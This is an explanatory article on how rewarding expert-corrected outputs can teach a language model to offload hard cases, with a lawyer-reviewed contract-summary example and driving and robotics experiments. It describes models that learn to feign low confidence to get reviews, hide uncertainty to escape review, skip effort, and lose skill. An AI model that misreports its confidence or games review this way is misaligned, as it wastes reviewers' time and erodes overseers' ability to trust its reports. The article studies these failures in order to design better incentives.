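# Credit for expert-corrected outputs and the incentive to offload hard cases onto human reviewers

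## The review loop and the reward for a corrected output

Language models and other AI systems often work with a human expert who corrects the outputs that the model marks as possibly wrong. Developers who train a model in this arrangement have to decide how much reward it gets for a corrected output. Machine-learning researchers call this a credit assignment problem, because several steps led to the result and the training process has to divide the reward among them. The division matters because training makes rewarded behaviour more common. If a corrected output earns as much as one the model got right alone, the model can get high reward by leaving the hard work to the expert. But if every correction greatly reduces the reward, the model gets more by leaving doubtful outputs unmarked.

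Suppose a company asks a language model for the payment terms in a service agreement, and the model answers that payment is due within 45 days of the invoice. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, a paper from the contract-software firm Robin AI and Amazon Web Services (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar answer as an example and points out that it omits the supplier's right to suspend services if the customer falls behind. Four lawyers told the researchers how they catch such omissions. The lawyers compare the answer with the contract sentence by sentence and open each citation. One also searches the contract for key words, in case the answer missed a clause, and then scrolls through the whole document a last time.

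Lawyer review takes time, so a firm wants its lawyers to check only the answers that need it. Enguehard and colleagues tested a rule for sorting answers, using scores from a model separate from the one that drafted them. Answers with a perfect score for correctness and a high score for relevance skipped review, and the rest went to a lawyer. They estimated that this would save up to 50% of review time on the firm's own contracts and up to 30% on a public set. The incentive problem arises when the drafting model instead reports its own confidence, because that report then determines whether a lawyer checks its answer.

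### From draft to update

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for acting. Given a contract and a question, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward is a number that scores the result. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) sets out the simplest version for language models, in which the policy gives one response to a question, the response receives a reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected reward.

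Adding a reviewer gives the loop more steps. The model first writes a draft, the output before any reviewer touches it, which is correct with probability p. The model can raise p through effort, such as longer reasoning or a second look at the definitions clause. This effort reduces the model's reward by k, often because a penalty on long responses lowers the reward for slow, careful reasoning.

The model then reports how confident it is, and a cut-off called the confidence threshold turns this report into a decision. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that a model say "I don't know" whenever its confidence falls below a set target. In the contract case, a summary goes to the lawyer if the model's confidence in it is below the threshold. Sending an output to review is a handoff, whether the model asks for review outright or just reports low confidence.

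Feigned uncertainty means reporting less confidence than the model's success rate warrants, and hidden uncertainty means reporting more, so doubtful outputs escape review. Laziness is a separate problem. A model that skips the work and produces a draft with a 30% chance of being right still reports its confidence accurately if it reports 30%.

After a handoff, the lawyer repairs the draft to produce the correction, which is correct with probability h. The policy then receives a reward and is updated. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning*, built the full loop for a small language model that can call a large one for help. For each question, they sample a group of responses from the small model. Where a response calls for help, they append the large model's answer. They score each response and subtract the group's average score. The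 update then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

They compute the reward on the whole response, including the helper's part, but update only the small model, and only on the text it wrote itself. A good answer from the helper can therefore make the small model more likely to call for help next time, and to repeat whatever it wrote before calling. Their helper is a stronger model rather than a person, as in most experiments of this kind, but the same structure applies to the lawyer.

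### Two uses of a correction

A corrected summary can serve as an example to imitate and can also count as an outcome that earns reward. The incentive to offload hard cases onto human reviewers comes from rewarding the corrected summary.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a developer can use a user's edit to a model's draft. The developer can train the model to reproduce the edited text, or to prefer it over the draft, which is safer when the user fixed only the worst parts and left the rest mediocre. The developer can also penalize the model for each small change needed to turn the draft into the edited text. This penalty is a reward signal, but it discourages offloading because a draft that needs heavy repair scores badly. Simulated users made the edits in the experiments, so the results are better evidence about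 the training methods than about how people edit.

In robotics, a human correction can both provide training data and affect the reward. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a human operator can take over a robot arm, replacing the policy's action with their own. The reward comes from an automatic classifier trained to tell success from failure, so the takeover affects the reward by affecting whether the task succeeds. An older method, HG-DAgger, collects the same kind of takeover but uses it only for supervised learning, in which the robot learns to copy the operator.

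Training the model only to copy the lawyer's corrected text teaches it to write more like the lawyer. It gives the model no reason to seek corrections, because the decision to flag the draft receives no reward. But if the corrected summary is rewarded, the update strengthens everything the model did on the way to it, including writing a careless draft and flagging it for the lawyer. Under full credit, a corrected output receives the same reward as an unaided correct one, so writing a careless draft and flagging it can be the behaviour with the highest reward.

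### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a model hands off too much or too little depends on what the organisation should want. Let a correct final summary be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Let c be the review cost, meaning what a review costs the organisation in those units. The review fee, λ, is the amount the reward function deducts from the model's reward when a review takes place. The lawyer's time determines c, but the developer chooses λ and may set it above or below c.

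Now take a finished draft. If nobody reviews it, its expected value is p. If the lawyer reviews it, the expected value is h, less the cost c. Review is the better choice when h − c is greater than p, so the organisation's best rule for a fixed draft is to review when

p < h − c.

The rule comes from work on learning to defer, of which *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gave an early formal treatment. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves the rule for a pair of models, where the first should pass an input to the second exactly when the second's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of the call. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent for numerical predictions, where asking an expert is worthwhile if it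 reduces the expected error by more than the fee. The expert in that paper can be a human or another model.

A single confidence threshold implements this rule perfectly if h is the same for every contract. Jitkrittum and colleagues show how it can fail when h varies. Suppose the lawyer knows leases well and patents badly, so that h is 0.5 on a patent licence, and c is 0.2. A patent summary with p at 0.4 looks like an obvious candidate for review, but h − c is only 0.3 and the firm does better to keep the draft. (It would do better still to hire a patent lawyer.)

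Treating h as unrelated to p can be roughly right, even though a bad draft gives the lawyer more errors to miss. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who knows how often drafts are wrong and keeps looking until the chance of a remaining error is too small to justify another minute. That stopping point is the same for good and bad drafts, though bad drafts take longer to reach it. With illustrative figures of 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 minutes to repair it and 600 minutes lost if it is missed, the reviewer stops when the remaining chance is about 0.85%, which puts h above 0.99.

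The reviewer has to know the error rate, and a model's confidence report is one way to learn it. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. If human reviewers respond similarly, an overconfident report lowers h even for drafts that reach the lawyer.

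As for the size of c, OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on real professional tasks, describes a workflow in which an expert reviews the model's attempts and does the job personally if none is good enough. Lijo calculates from its figures that review time alone limits GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times. Reviewing an attempt therefore takes more than a quarter of the time the expert would need to do the whole task, not counting any repairs.

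### The running example

Let h = 1, so the lawyer is always right, and let c = 0.2 and k = 0.05. The organisation then wants a review whenever p is below 0.8. The model is given easy contracts, which might have their payment terms in a single clause, and hard ones, which might spread them over a main agreement and two side letters.

| Contract | p without effort | p with effort | Best handling after effort |
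|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 0.9 | Keep the draft |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.4 | Send it to the lawyer |

On the easy contract, effort determines whether the lawyer should review the draft. A careful draft is worth 0.9 without review, or 0.85 after subtracting k. A careless draft needs review, which leaves the firm with 0.8. On the hard contract, the lawyer needs to review both careful and careless drafts.

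Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a wrong decision about a handoff loses the difference between p and h − c. Sending the careful easy draft to the lawyer loses 0.1, while letting the careful hard draft through without review loses 0.4. At these settings, hiding doubt about one hard draft loses as much as four unnecessary reviews of easy ones.

A reviewed hard contract yields 0.8 whether p was 0.1 or 0.4, and effort subtracts 0.05, so if each contract is judged on its own, the model should not make the effort. This calculation leaves out all the reasons for wanting effort on drafts that a lawyer will correct anyway.

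### Why effort matters on a draft the lawyer will correct

The most important reason is that the model is still learning. If it never seriously attempts side letters, reinforcement learning has no good attempts to reward, and p stays near 0.1 however many contracts the model processes.

A firm might also train its model with lawyers at hand and then sell it to customers who have none. In *EAPO*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) train a model for this situation on mathematics. The model can consult a larger expert model during training, but its access shrinks as training goes on, and at test time it works alone. It averaged 64.1% on three sets of competition problems, against 59.2% for a model trained by reinforcement learning with no expert. Evidently, help during training can improve how a model performs alone, at least when the training also pushes it to rely on its own reasoning.

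*Joint Continual Learning of Local Language Models and Cloud Offloading Decisions* (2026) offers a respectable counterargument, that a small model should offload some problems even during training. The paper argues that a small model has limited capacity, and that training it on problems it can't solve wastes that capacity at the expense of what it already knows. In a demonstration, models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters lost much of their mathematical ability after further training on code, while a 7-billion-parameter model kept most of it. The argument is weaker for the hard contract in the running example, where effort quadruples the chance of a correct draft, than for a contract on which effort achieves nothing.

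In Lijo's model, with the illustrative figures above, a better draft also takes the lawyer less time to check and repair. A hard draft takes about 32 minutes if it is wrong 90% of the time and about 27 minutes if it is wrong 60% of the time. For the easy contract, the time drops from 29 minutes to 13. However, *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) reports only a weak link between the quality of a machine translation and the time people took to edit it. Among the eight best systems, one extra point on a standard quality score went with about half a second less per word, but the trend did not hold across a larger set. Human-written reference translations did take the least time to edit. So a much better draft probably saves the lawyer time, but a slightly better one may not. The running example leaves this effect out and holds c at 0.2 for every draft.

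### Feigning without intent

The mechanism doesn't require the model to scheme, although words like "feigned" and "hidden" suggest that it does. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever computations inside the model led to rewarded actions. *Physics of RL* adds that a model can learn to take high-reward actions without representing the concept of reward. At the extreme, it could memorise a table of which action to take in each training situation.

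Suppose that, early in training, the model's responses to easy contracts vary roughly at random. A few pair a good draft with a needlessly low confidence report. The lawyer reviews those drafts and corrects the occasional error, so the results score slightly above the group's average. The update makes low reports on easy contracts a little more common, and the next round does the same. After enough rounds, the model reports 30% confidence in drafts that are right 90% of the time. It can learn to do this without representing the lawyer, the reward or the difference between the two numbers.

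## What full credit for corrections teaches

Under full credit, a draft that the model submits alone earns p on average, and a draft that it hands to the lawyer earns h, however bad the draft was. The model therefore gets more reward from a handoff whenever

h > p.

The organisation wants a review only when h − c > p, so the two rules differ by the review cost. Under full credit, every draft with p between h − c and h goes to the lawyer, although the firm would do better to use those drafts unreviewed. In the running example, these are all the drafts from p = 0.8 up to certainty. If a confidence threshold triggers the review, the model gets every draft reviewed by reporting low confidence on all of them, and its reports no longer help the lawyer tell easy contracts from hard ones.

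Effort raises p, but p affects the reward only if the draft stands. On a draft that goes to the lawyer, effort costs k and earns nothing. The model has four options for each contract:

| What the model does | Model's reward, easy | Value to the firm, easy | Model's reward, hard | Value to the firm, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works and submits | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Works and hands off | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
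| Skips the work and submits | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Skips the work and hands off | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The model earns the most on both contracts by skipping the work and handing off. On the hard contract, this is also the firm's best option if each contract is judged on its own. On the easy one, the firm gets 0.80 instead of the 0.85 it could have had, and this loss grows one for one with the review cost c. If a review cost 0.5, the easy contract would yield 0.50 instead of 0.85, but the model's reward for handing it off would still be 1.00, so the training signal would not reflect the firm's larger loss.

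A model can start handing off easy contracts slowly and then speed up. Suppose it hands off a random share q of them. Effort adds 0.6 to p, but only drafts that aren't handed off benefit, so effort is worthwhile only while 0.6 × (1 − q) is more than 0.05, or until q reaches about 92%. Below that rate, a handoff beats a careful easy draft by only 0.1, so the pressure to hand off is weak at first. Above it, effort is no longer worthwhile and p falls to 0.3, so a handoff beats an uncorrected draft by 0.7. Recovery is then hard because the model's own drafts get very little credit without effort.

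Language models trained with free help have collapsed in this way too, but the early evidence comes from simulated driving.

### Driving agents that forced takeovers

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) used a method called EGPO to train a simulated car with a guardian. The guardian is another driving policy, trained beforehand, so the main experiments involve no human. At every step, the guardian calculates how likely it would be to choose the action the learning agent proposes, and it takes over if that probability is too low. The reward is based on progress along the road, plus a bonus of 20 for arriving, and it counts whether the agent or the guardian is driving.

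The full method also limits takeovers by subtracting a penalty for them from the agent's objective. It adjusts the penalty during training to keep the number of takeovers near a target. Peng and colleagues tested the agent without the guardian on 50 road scenes it had not seen in training. It reached its destination 85% of the time, about as often as the guardian. When they removed the penalty, takeovers became extremely frequent and the agent learned to drive straight for the edge of the road. Its success rate without the guardian was 0%. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds, so this failure was not limited to one run.

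The agent in EGPO could not ask for help. The guardian stepped in only when it judged an action to be bad, so the agent could bring about a takeover only by driving badly. A language model that reports its own confidence can get a review more easily, by writing a good draft and reporting low confidence. Under the sorting rule that Enguehard and colleagues tested, however, a separate model scores the drafts and sends the weak ones to a lawyer. If the drafting model received full credit for the corrected answers under that rule, it would have to write a draft bad enough to fail the check in order to get a review, much as the EGPO agent had to drive badly.

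Another EGPO experiment suggests how much an agent can learn from takeovers when it is penalized for them. Peng and colleagues set the driving reward to zero, leaving takeovers as the only training signal. The agent still reached its destination 79% of the time.

### A human at the wheel

The same group next replaced the guardian with a person. In Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, one human used a steering wheel and pedals to take control whenever the simulated car seemed to be heading for trouble. Training with this method, called HACO, lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the human drove for roughly 8,300 of those steps. The agent then drove alone on new roads and succeeded 83% of the time, averaged over three training runs.

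HACO gives the agent no reward from the simulator. Instead, it uses human takeovers to learn a proxy value, an estimate of how good each action is. At each takeover, training raises the estimate for the human's action and lowers it for the agent's proposed action. It also passes these values back to the steps that led to the takeover. The resulting estimates reflect the human and the agent driving together, so a situation that the human is about to rescue can get a high value. To counter this, HACO subtracts a takeover cost.

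When Li and colleagues removed that cost, the agent drove directly toward the road boundary, and its test success fell to 0%. HACO closely resembles full credit but is not an exact case of it, because the agent benefited from a learned estimate of the value the human had created, not from a measured reward. EGPO is the closer match because it counted real driving reward during takeovers.

The form of the cost mattered as well. HACO bases the cost on the difference in direction between the agent's action and the human's, from 0 when they agree to 2 when they point opposite ways. It applies this cost only at the first step of each takeover. Li and colleagues also tried a flat cost of 1 whenever the human intervened. In the test, that agent did not move from its starting point, so it too had 0% success.

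They blame the timing of the takeovers. A person reacts a moment late, and by then the agent may already be steering out of danger. A flat penalty punishes that good action, while a penalty based on direction barely does, because the human is steering the same way. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because switching to a flat penalty also changed the size of the penalty for a typical takeover. A penalty that was too high could have made standing still the best policy.

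Li and colleagues ran each of these two variants only once, because human time was scarce. The finding that the car drives toward the boundary is still fairly secure, since EGPO showed it with five seeds, but the evidence for the stationary car is one run with one driver. Later work with human takeovers kept the takeover penalty in some form. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) penalises takeovers and also penalises disturbing the traffic behind the car.

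### Crediting an action that a filter replaced

Robotics researchers had already encountered a simpler version of the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield, a program that checks each action against a formal safety rule and replaces any action that breaks it. Suppose the agent chooses to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and braking earns a reward. The agent can learn that braking was worthwhile, but it is less obvious what it should learn about accelerating, the action it chose.

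Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers. The training process can punish the unsafe choice, or it can give that choice the reward that the replacement earned. If the unsafe choice gets the replacement's reward, it can become part of the best policy, because the shield always turns it into something safe. The agent never has to learn to avoid it, and the shield has to stay on permanently. (They keep the shield on after punishment too, since punishment doesn't guarantee that the agent will drop every unsafe action.)

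*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the possibilities into four rules, each with a rough counterpart in the contract case.

| Rule | Action that gets the credit | Reward | Counterpart for a corrected summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The agent's choice | What the replacement earned | Full credit |
| Adaption penalty | The agent's choice | The same, less a penalty | Full credit less a review fee |
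| Safe action | The replacement | What it earned | Rewarding the lawyer's text itself |
| Both | Each of the two | Penalty on the choice, none on the replacement | A fee, plus learning from the lawyer's text |

Experiments have given mixed results on whether the penalty helps an agent learn its task. Krasowski and colleagues found that it improved training on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor. But in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, only a version without penalties found the best path. That version also let the robot rank three actions for the shield to choose from, and the robot did worse without the ranking. Full credit can therefore produce good results while the shield is running.

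Under the naive rule, many different choices lead to the same replacement and the same reward, a problem called action aliasing. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that the learned value then becomes flat across all the choices the filter would replace. In the contract case, a summary with one wrong date and a summary of the wrong contract can both come back from the lawyer as the same correct text. Because both earn 1, the reward doesn't distinguish the nearly correct draft from the other, and the agent has no incentive to make its next draft better.

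The usual remedy is to deduct a penalty at each intervention, often the squared distance between the agent's choice and the safe action. A near miss is then penalized less than a large error. The edit penalty that Misra and colleagues describe works similarly for text.

### Learning methods that ignore corrections

Whether an agent comes to rely on corrections also depends on how it learns. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study agents whose supervisor sometimes changes an action before it happens. One method is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Their version updates the estimate for the action that actually took place. They prove that such an agent ends up ignoring the supervisor and settles on the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. By contrast, a method that searches directly for the policy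 with the highest total reward takes the interventions into account.

They demonstrate the difference in a small artificial world where the reward has a flaw the agent can exploit. The supervisor first simulates the agent's behaviour and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. The Q-learning agent tried the exploit in both the simulation and the real task, and the supervisor stopped it. An agent trained by direct search behaved well in the simulation, then used the exploit in the real task and earned more reward than the Q-learning agent. Each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 training runs.

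A language model trained with the method of Fang and colleagues should also learn to take advantage of corrections, because its reward includes credit for the helper's work.

The proof for crediting only the executed action requires every action to be executed repeatedly in every situation. A filter that blocks every unsafe action breaks this condition, and the agent never learns what those actions would have led to.

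### Where full credit does no harm

Full credit is the right rule in some settings. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the agent out of the region where it can be kept safe. The agent gets full credit, because its chosen action receives the reward that the filtered action earned. The paper proves that an optimal policy under this rule does as well as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays on during deployment. In tests on standard simulated tasks, the filter prevented every safety violation during training, and the agents' final performance was at least as good as that of agents trained without it.

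If review is free in the contract example, c is 0 and the organisation's rule becomes "review when p is below h", which is exactly what full credit teaches. For an automatic filter, c is close to 0 because the filter can check an action in a few thousandths of a second. That isn't true of review by a lawyer, and a customer may not have a lawyer.

An intervention can also have a drawback for the system it corrects. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robots that keep the same filter in training and in use. Because training includes the effects of each override on the task, the robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. By contrast, a legal correction only improves the summary, so any penalty for the model has to come from the reward function.

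### Wasted reviews and lost skill

Full credit can cause a model to hand off too much and can also leave it less able to work alone. A firm can have either problem without the other.

A model might still work carefully on easy contracts but report low confidence in every draft. The firm would then pay for reviews it doesn't need, but if the lawyer left, the model's drafts would still be right 90% of the time.

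The opposite can happen with hard contracts. The firm wants the lawyer to see all of them, so a model that hands off every one seems to be doing exactly what it should. But if it has stopped working on them, its drafts are right 10% of the time instead of 40%. Nobody notices while the lawyer is there, because every corrected summary is right, but a customer without a lawyer would notice at once.

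Comparing the handoff rate with the organisation's rule reveals the wasted reviews, but finding the lost skill requires a test with the help switched off. Both problems appeared with EGPO, where takeovers rose sharply during training and the success rate afterwards was 0%. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) warn that an agent may grow dependent on its filter and perform poorly without it, though they add that this doesn't matter if the filter stays on.

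Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured how large the hidden loss can be. They trained simulated robots to cross a shared space while a filter corrected any action that would cause a collision. In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, robots trained with a standard learning method called soft actor-critic still reached every goal after the filter was switched off, but they collided in 98.3% of test episodes. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to action aliasing, in which the learning method overvalues unsafe actions because the filter has repaired their consequences.

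When the researchers switched to a method that learns only from the safe actions the robots actually carried out, collisions fell to 8%. The learning algorithm changed along with the credit rule, so credit may not account for the whole improvement. The remaining collisions seem to have happened because the filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions during training, so they had no practice getting out of them. The researchers then invented near-collisions and trained the policy to copy what the filter would do in them, and collisions in the original setting fell to zero.

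The missing experience mattered far more when there were many robots. With sixteen, the policy that had learned only from safe actions collided in every episode, while the one with the extra training collided in 7% of episodes. A language model that passes every hard contract to a lawyer may have a similar gap in experience. Even with better credit for its drafts, it can't learn much about problems it never works through.

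Gadipudi and colleagues also tested an approach that still credits the robot's own choice but penalizes filter interventions and movement toward a collision. In the same three-robot setting, collisions fell to 44% of episodes, but only 11% of the robots reached their goals. They point out that every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something, so the penalty discourages all of them. As with HACO's stationary car, the penalty discouraged the robots from doing the task as well as from making mistakes.

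## Charging a fee for review

The simplest way to discourage unnecessary handoffs is to charge the model the same review fee, λ, for each one, however good or bad the draft is. A handoff then earns h − λ instead of h, so the model gets more reward from handing off whenever

p < h − λ.

This matches the organisation's rule, p < h − c, when λ = c, so for a finished draft the developer should charge the actual cost of the review. The rule is a version of Chow's rule from 1970. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states it for a fixed model with access to an expert.

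To follow the rule, the model only needs to know which side of the threshold p falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a cost of 0.2, where a classifier should keep any prediction that is more than 80% likely to be right. Whether the true figure is 88% or 96% makes no difference. Errors near the threshold do matter, though, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against relying on Chow's rule when confidence scores are only estimates. Even when the fee gives the model the right incentive, a model that misjudges its drafts will keep some it should send for review and send some it should keep.

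### Fees that are too low or too high

Suppose the firm sends the lawyer every draft with a reported confidence below 80%. At a fee of 0.1, the model gains from a handoff on any draft with p below 0.9. To get a review for a draft that is 85% likely to be right, it has to feign uncertainty by reporting a confidence below 80%. At a fee of 0.3, the model gains from a handoff only when p is below 0.7. It then earns more on a draft that is 75% likely to be right if it hides its uncertainty by reporting a confidence above 80%.

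A small error in the fee costs the firm little. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the firm loses an average of (λ − c)²/2 per contract. With c at 0.2, the firm loses 0.02 if review is free, 0.005 if the fee is 0.1, and 0.18 if the fee is 0.8. Overcharging can cost more than undercharging here only because the fee can be further above 0.2 than below it.

The running example compares a fee of 0.2 with a fee of 0.8. The table gives the model's reward for each option.

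| What the model does | Easy, λ = 0.2 | Hard, λ = 0.2 | Easy, λ = 0.8 | Hard, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works and submits | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Works and hands off | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Skips the work and submits | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Skips the work and hands off | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At λ = 0.2, the model works on the easy contract and submits it, but hands off the hard one without attempting it. Its reward equals the value to the firm in every row, so the action with the highest reward for each contract is also the one the firm would choose.

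At λ = 0.8, the model still handles the easy contract properly. On the hard one, it does the work but reaches only a 40% chance of being right, and it submits the draft unreviewed. The firm gets 0.35 instead of 0.80. If the 80% confidence threshold determines which drafts the lawyer sees, the model also has to report double its real chance of success to avoid review.

Any fee between 0.15 and 0.65 would lead the model to handle both contracts correctly. The range is wide because the example has no borderline contracts. A firm with many drafts near p = 0.8 would have to set the fee more carefully.

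HACO's flat takeover penalty, which left the car stationary, may have been an excessive penalty of this kind. The training reward in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when to ask a human for help, guards against the same outcome. The agent gains 0.3 for a question about a real obstacle to the task and loses 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or about something already resolved. On these figures alone, asking raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a one in four chance of being useful. At the end of the task, the agent also receives a reward equal to the share of obstacles it uncovered, and nothing if it uncovered none. This condition is meant to prevent "degenerate policies that avoid asking".

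### Why a flat fee doesn't reward effort before a handoff

A handoff earns h − λ whether or not the model worked on the draft, so effort before a handoff only lowers the model's payoff by k, as under full credit.

No flat fee makes "works and hands off" the best row in the table. If the fee is below 0.65, the model hands the lawyer a careless draft. Raising it above 0.65 makes the model draft the hard contract carefully, but only by making it stop handing the contract off, so the lawyer never sees the draft.

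That suits the firm if it judges each contract on its own, but a flat fee doesn't reflect what the model would learn from working on hard ones. Effort could be worthwhile if a careful draft made the lawyer's correction more reliable by more than 0.05, but in the running example the lawyer is already always right. To reward effort, the developer has to make the reward depend on the draft's quality.

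### Errors that earn reward anyway

So far, we have assumed that a wrong draft earns nothing if the model submits it without review. In practice, human and automated graders will miss some errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that language models used as graders may occasionally score an incorrect bluff as correct.

Let m be the probability that a wrong, unreviewed output earns the full reward. Submitting a draft is then worth p + m(1 − p) to the model. With h = 1, handing off is the better choice when

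p < 1 − λ/(1 − m).

With m = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. For a finished draft, a reviewer missing half the errors has the same effect as doubling the fee to 0.4. The model no longer reports its uncertainty about drafts that are 60% to 80% likely to be right, even though the developer set the fee equal to the review cost.

At m = 0.5, the model still sends the hard contract to the lawyer. Once m passes 0.75, the model does better by working on the contract itself and submitting the result. Above about 0.83, it does best by submitting a draft without doing the work, because the grader passes most wrong drafts anyway.

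One possible remedy is to cut the fee to c(1 − m), or 0.1 here, which returns the threshold to 0.8. But on the easy contract, a careful draft that the model submits then earns 0.90, after accounting for effort and missed errors. A careless draft that it hands off earns the same, so the model no longer has an incentive to put effort into easy contracts.

Audits avoid this problem. Suppose a lawyer checks a random share r of the outputs that the model didn't hand off, and each error the lawyer catches earns the model −F. A wrong output then earns (1 − r)m − rF on average. Setting this to zero gives the audit rate that makes errors worthless to the model again:

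r = m/(m + F).

With m = 0.5, the lawyer has to audit one output in three if F = 1, or one in nine if F = 4. Either rate restores the threshold of 0.8 and all the rewards in the λ = 0.2 columns above, including the reward for working on easy contracts.

The size of the penalty therefore determines how much auditing costs. If an audit costs the same 0.2 as a review, checking one output in three adds about 0.067 to the cost of each submitted draft. That is more than the 0.05 the firm gains on the easy contract when the model works alone instead of sending the lawyer a careless draft. Unless the audit comes in time to correct the summary, reviewing every easy contract would be better for the firm. Checking one output in nine adds only 0.022.

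A very large F would let the firm audit even less often, but the training signal would then depend on a few heavy penalties and become noisy. The formula also assumes that an audit catches every error. If the lawyer catches only half, the firm has to audit twice as often.

### What the review cost contains

The most obvious part of c is the expert's time. In *GDPval*, experts spent an average of 109 minutes assessing a model's work, at a cost of $86, compared with 404 minutes and $361 for doing the task themselves. If a correct result is worth $361, c is about 0.24, close to the 0.2 in the running example. But c is measured relative to the value of a correct result, so it falls as that value rises. If a correct result is worth $10,000 to the firm, c is less than 0.01, and full credit is nearly the right rule.

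The $86 covers assessment but not repairs. *GDPval* reports a 39% success rate for GPT-5, the share of comparisons in which experts preferred its work to a human expert's. If the expert redoes every task that fails, the average bill is about $306.

A handoff can also delay other work. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a language model that hands cases to a shared queue of experts who are perfectly accurate but have limited time. The best rule still uses a threshold, but the threshold also accounts for how much each new case delays the others.

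Suppose a review costs 0.2 in the lawyer's time, each waiting contract costs 0.01 per round, and the lawyer finishes a review in half of all rounds. Their formula for clearing a queue adds 0.02 in waiting costs for a contract that joins an empty queue and 0.2 for one that joins nine others. The total cost of the handoff therefore rises from 0.22 to 0.40, and the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.60. In tests on medical exam questions, a rule that ignored the queue did worse only when experts couldn't keep up with demand.

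Content moderation has the same problem on a much larger scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts for each reviewer. It proposes sending a post to review only if the loss this avoids is greater than the delay it causes. It also points out that each review produces a label from which the classifier can learn, so a review can be worthwhile even when it does little for the post itself. A developer might therefore want a lower fee early in training, when the model learns the most from each label.

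### Reviewers who stop looking

A lawyer who finds nothing wrong with most flagged drafts may start to skim them. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) analyse a paid reviewer who can check an AI's output or approve it unchecked. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the minimum pay that keeps the reviewer checking grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the AI's error rate. The minimum is therefore nine times as high when 10% of drafts are wrong as when 90% are. More elaborate payment rules based on accuracy can slow this growth, but the required pay still rises without limit as errors become rare.

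A review fee that starts slightly too low can become much too low, because the model fills the queue with good drafts and the firm then has to pay more for careful reviews or accept worse ones. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarising related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, adds that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a small share of the outputs and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for checking then depends on the planted errors, even if natural errors are rare. But the bonus may need to be large. In their simplest example, with errors planted in 5% of tasks, it must be 20 times the cost of a fully careful check to get a reviewer to catch half of all errors.

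Experiments with people support the concern about attention. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters with the help of boxes drawn by a mock model. As the boxes became more accurate, people became faster and more accurate overall, but also more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. An AI reviewer can react more sharply. When Lijo told an AI reviewer the drafter's true error rate and the cost of a missed error, the reviewer checked either all nine figures or none in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it usually checked none.

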